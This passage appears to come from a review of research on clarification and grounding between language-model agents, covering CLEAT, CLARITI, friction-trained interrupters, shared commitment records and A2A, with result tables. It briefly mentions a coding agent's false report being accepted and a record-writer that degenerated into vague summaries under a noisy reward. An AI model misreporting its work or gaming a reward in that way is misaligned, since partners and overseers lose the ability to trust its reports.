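The researchers also used expected information gain, a measure of how much an answer would reveal about the user's goal, to choose which questions the agent tried in training. Compared with no guidance, this raised scores in four of six settings and lowered them in the other two. Guidance by *g* did better than information gain in all six. Questions that reveal more about the user's goal evidently don't always reveal what the task requires.

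A controller like this might help with the scheduling example, because after training on many failed meetings it could learn that asking about time zones is useful even when the request looks clear. But CLEAT's controller can only choose from topics that a fixed component proposes, so it could ask about time zones only if that component proposed them.

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, estimate how useful a question is without running the whole task each time. They had GPT-5 rewrite real bug reports with some information removed, which cut a coding agent's success rate from 43.8 to 23.7 per cent. They estimated which kinds of information best predicted success. Error messages and similar evidence ranked highest, followed by details of how to make the fix, but the estimates were too uncertain to make this order firm.

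They used these findings to train CLARITI, a questioner with 8 billion parameters. Its reward is the average of four scores, which measure whether its questions

- avoid asking for what the report already contains,
- are specific to this report and don't repeat one another,
- ask for something the user can supply, and
- concern the kinds of information that matter most for success.

If a set of questions fails an early test, it gets no credit for later ones. Otherwise, CLARITI could score well by asking for information the user had already supplied, since those questions are always easy to answer.

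On 250 damaged reports, a simulated user answered the questions before the coding agent began work.

| Questioner | Tasks solved (%) | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6 | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8 | 3.0 |
| None, but with the full report | 41.6 | 0 |

CLARITI solved three more tasks than GPT-5, so the two were about equally effective, but CLARITI asked 41 per cent fewer questions. Of its questions, 26 per cent were about error information, compared with 10 per cent for GPT-5. For one bug report, GPT-5 nano asked only for information the report already contained, GPT-5 asked only for information the user couldn't know, and CLARITI asked no questions.

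The user could answer only about 37 per cent of the questions from either CLARITI or GPT-5. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues removed the reward for answerable questions, the agent's success rate dropped to 24.4 per cent. They conclude that unanswerable questions actively harm the agent by cluttering its context. This overstates the result, since 24.4 per cent is still slightly better than asking nothing. GPT-5 nano's questions were no more answerable, and the agent solved 29.6 per cent with them.

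Whether a question is answerable depends on who receives it. A person who reports a bug usually can't describe the program's internal state, but another coding agent might be able to look it up. An orchestrator may know the user's purpose but nothing about the files. A version of CLARITI for handoffs would have to learn what each partner is likely to know.

### Asking often and asking well

Both studies show why the rate of asking is a poor measure of judgement. Suppose a share *d* of instructions have gaps, and an agent asks a question in a share *a* of those and a share *b* of the complete ones. Its judgement is correct in

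*da* + (1 − *d*)(1 − *b*)

of all cases. An agent that always asks scores *d*, and an agent that never asks scores 1 − *d*. If half the instructions have gaps, both are right half the time, although one of them has the highest possible rate of asking.

CLEAT measured this kind of judgement on IN3, a set of complete and incomplete instructions. The untrained Qwen3-4B was right 65.7 per cent of the time and the trained one 84.0 per cent. An agent that notices missing details must also obtain them, and the trained agent recovered about 68 per cent, weighted by importance.

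### Interrupting a group that disagrees

Two agents can have all the details and still draw opposite conclusions, in which case asking about a missing detail won't help. In *Frictional Agent Alignment Framework*, Nath, Graff and colleagues (2025) call this a frictive state, in which one member of a group believes something relevant to the task and another sees evidence against it. They train an extra agent to interrupt at such moments and prompt the others to look at the evidence again, without supplying an answer or taking a side.

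One of their tasks is a well-known reasoning puzzle. Four cards show D, A, 4 and 7, and the group must pick the fewest cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7. Turning over the 4 doesn't help, because the rule holds whatever is on the back. If some members want to turn it over, the extra agent might ask what they would learn if they found no vowel there.

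In records of 500 human groups at this puzzle, people made such remarks only about 3.5 times per discussion. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o write most of the training material, which paired a better and a worse remark for each disagreement. They trained Llama 3 8B to minimise the average of

(1 − *β*(Δ*R* + Δ*R*′))².

Δ*R* is how far training has shifted the model towards the better remark and away from the worse one when its input includes a description of the disagreement. Δ*R*′ is the same shift when the input is only the dialogue. The formula pushes their sum towards 1/*β*, so the model learns from both the disagreement and the conversation around it.

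GPT-4o, acting as a judge, preferred the trained model's remarks on the card puzzle to those of a more simply trained version 75.7 per cent of the time. For models trained with three standard methods, the figure was between 69 and 71 per cent. This is weak evidence about grounding because GPT-4o had also written and ranked the training remarks, and no group had to respond to the new ones.

A later study, *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate* (Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy, 2026), tested what happens when partners do respond. Separate copies of GPT-4o played the members of each group and could resist or reinterpret the remark. In an example from an extended version of the paper (Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy, 2025), the extra agent suggests turning an odd number but doesn't mention dropping the 4. A partner adds the 7 to its earlier choice, and the group turns A, 4 and 7, which is one card too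 many.

If the extra agent makes remark *a*′ with probability *π*ᵢ(*a*′), and its partners turn *a*′ into *a* with probability *π*꜀(*a* | *a*′), then the chance that the group acts on *a* is

*P*(*a*) = Σ *π*ᵢ(*a*′) *π*꜀(*a* | *a*′),

summed over all the remarks it could make. Common forms of preference training choose *a*′ as if partners always took it as intended. The researchers prove that such training is optimal only when partners leave the remark unchanged. Clark and Schaefer made much the same point about people's contributions to a conversation.

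They compared six training methods, three of which are shown in the table below. In one condition partners could reinterpret the remarks, and in the other their instructions required them to. The second task was to work out the weights of coloured blocks, and the last two columns give the average size of the common ground the groups reached.

| Training of the extra agent | Card puzzle solved, free (%) | Card puzzle solved, made to reinterpret (%) | Common ground on weights, free | Common ground on weights, made to reinterpret |
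|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friction training | 48.5 | 52.6 | 5.1 | 8.3 |
| DPO, a standard preference method | 41.8 | 42.8 | 5.7 | 5.8 |
| Imitation of good remarks | 35.5 | 28.3 | 4.3 | 3.9 |

Friction training held up best when partners reinterpreted what they heard. Partners also changed their minds more often in that condition (33 per cent on the card puzzle, compared with 27 per cent). A partner that restates a remark in its own terms may engage with it more than one that simply agrees, but the study doesn't test that explanation. Not every measure improved. A more lenient score for the card puzzle fell slightly under friction training, and it also fell under the other five methods.

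The weights task shows why agreement should not be the only measure. When partners were free to reinterpret, groups with the DPO-trained agent built more common ground than groups with the friction-trained agent, but the former had an error rate of 16.6 per cent, compared with 7.1 per cent for the latter.

These results rank the extra agents against each other but include no group without an interrupter, so they can't show that interrupting is better than leaving a group alone. When to interrupt also remains an open problem. Nath and colleagues warn that too much friction could bring work to a halt, and suggest allowing it only when the task seems to be at risk, or at most once in a set number of messages.

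Interruptions seem best suited to the debates in which groups overruled a correct minority, because the disagreement is visible in the messages. They would do little for the scheduling agents, which appeared to agree.

### Recording what both sides have accepted

A shared record might prevent both problems if it showed what the parties had agreed on. İnan and colleagues propose that agents keep private notes separate from a public record of commitments, and that information enter the record only after one agent presents it and the others accept it. Asking for clarification would be an action an agent can plan, like searching or booking, and the agent would ask whenever its uncertainty about a partner's intention passed a threshold. Their proposal is a design argument drawn from older dialogue systems, and they haven't tested it on language model agents.

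Such a record could help prevent the failures in the battery example. If the orchestrator had to present the secrecy requirement to the subagent and wait for the subagent to accept it, the requirement would be less likely to be left out of the brief. The subagent's promise to reserve 5,000 batteries would also remain a proposal until the manager accepted it.

But the rule depends on what counts as acceptance. "2 PM" followed by "Confirmed" would pass, and the record would then contain a time that its two readers interpret differently. A coding agent's false report would also pass once its partner believed it.

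The agents also have to be able to use the record. In *Frame of Reference*, Mohapatra, Charlot and colleagues (2026) tested this with 400 questions about human conversations. In some conversations, two people describe the rooms they are in so that they can find each other. In others, they compare slightly different pictures. A typical question refers to something indirectly, for example by asking for the colour of the sofa in the second house the speaker visited. To answer, a model has to track who saw what and in which order.

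The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B either the whole conversation or one of several shorter records. Another model judged the answers, and the figures below are averages across all questions.

| What the model could consult | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Whole conversation | 32 |
| Structured record of objects, relations, events and speakers | 24 |
| Summary | 21 |
| Excerpts found by keyword search | 13 |
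| Whole conversation, with worked examples in the prompt | 49 |
| Whole conversation, after reinforcement learning | 51 |

The shorter records mostly worked less well than the full conversation because they left out relations needed to answer the questions. The structured record did relatively well on the conversations about rooms, but on the pictures it often merged the two people's similar images into one, erasing the distinction between private and shared information that İnan and colleagues want to preserve. Worked examples helped almost as much as training, so part of the original weakness came from how the model approached the task.

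Mohapatra and colleagues then tried training the model that writes the record, rewarding it whenever a second model used the record to answer correctly. With a fixed template, accuracy fell from 24 to 17 per cent. When the first model could choose its own format, it produced vague summaries and accuracy fell to 4 per cent.

They blame the reward, because a poor record earned one if the reader happened to answer correctly, while a good record earned nothing if the reader misused it. AgentAsk had a similar problem in one test on programming tasks. It scored 79.7 when only the final answer was rewarded, compared with 79.0 for the agents without AgentAsk and 83.6 with the full set of rewards. CLEAT avoids this problem by comparing runs that differ only in whether the agent asked. The same method might work for records if the writer were rewarded for the difference that adding or removing one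 entry makes to the reader's results over several tries.

The experiment used small models from 2024, and current models would surely answer more of the questions. It also tested whether a model can recall what people had said to each other, but agents that record their own agreements could choose clearer names from the start, which may make the record easier to use.

### What a fixed format can settle

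Many developers rely on standard formats instead. A2A (Agent2Agent), a protocol that Google introduced in 2025, lets an agent publish a description of its skills and receive tasks from other agents in a standard structure. The structure includes a status for tasks that need more input, which an agent can use to request clarification, but the agent still has to recognize when it needs clarification.

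A message format can remove an ambiguity that its designer foresaw. If a booking message must include a UTC offset with the time, the first scheduling agent has to specify London or New York time, and the second can see which it chose. For routine exchanges, this is surely better than asking every time. Required fields would also expose many of the data gaps in the AgentAsk audit.

Referential drift is harder to prevent with strict message fields. Two agents can exchange a valid price of €36 while one takes it to include tax and the other doesn't. Adding a field for tax would still leave unclear whether the price includes delivery. In the negotiation game, project_c was a valid name but referred to two different projects. İnan and colleagues therefore argue that protocols should let agents present, question and correct what they mean, as people do. The two approaches are compatible, since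 a protocol can have strict fields for the usual details and still let agents ask about unusual ones.

### New partners, longer tasks and actual repairs

Some evidence suggests that these gains carry over to new settings. Lin and colleagues trained AgentAsk on one framework and obtained similar gains in the others, but all the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini. CLEAT had the highest average score in two environments it hadn't seen in training, where simulated users answered its questions. CLARITI's test reports came from different software projects than its training reports. The friction-trained agent learned from simulated conversations about the blocks, but GPT-4o also preferred the agent's remarks for transcripts of real conversations.

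These are mostly changes of subject or setting. A harder test would give a trained agent a partner from another developer, with different habits and knowledge. The mixed pairs in the basket game did badly, so good results with one partner may not carry over to another.

Long tasks remain largely untested. AgentAsk used short benchmark problems, and CLARITI asked all its questions before the coding agent began, so its questions could not address problems that turned up later. An agent that works for days will need to ask about decisions that nobody foresaw and notice when an earlier answer no longer applies.

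Most of these studies also judge a remedy mainly by final scores. AgentAsk comes closer to measuring repair by reporting how many questions were settled immediately, but this shows only that no further question seemed necessary, which could be the case even after a reply of "Confirmed". The friction study counts changes of mind and adjusts its measure of the common ground's size for errors, though a change of mind isn't always a repair.

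CLEAT has the most direct measure, the share of requests in which the agent resolved every missing or mistaken point. The agent did this for 35 per cent of requests with missing information and 51 per cent of those with false premises, but its final answers were correct for 48 and 61 per cent, respectively. At least some correct answers therefore came from conversations that left part of the request unresolved. Larger models didn't reliably close this gap. When information was missing, the 8-billion-parameter version of CLEAT answered more requests correctly than the 4-billion-parameter version but fully resolved fewer.
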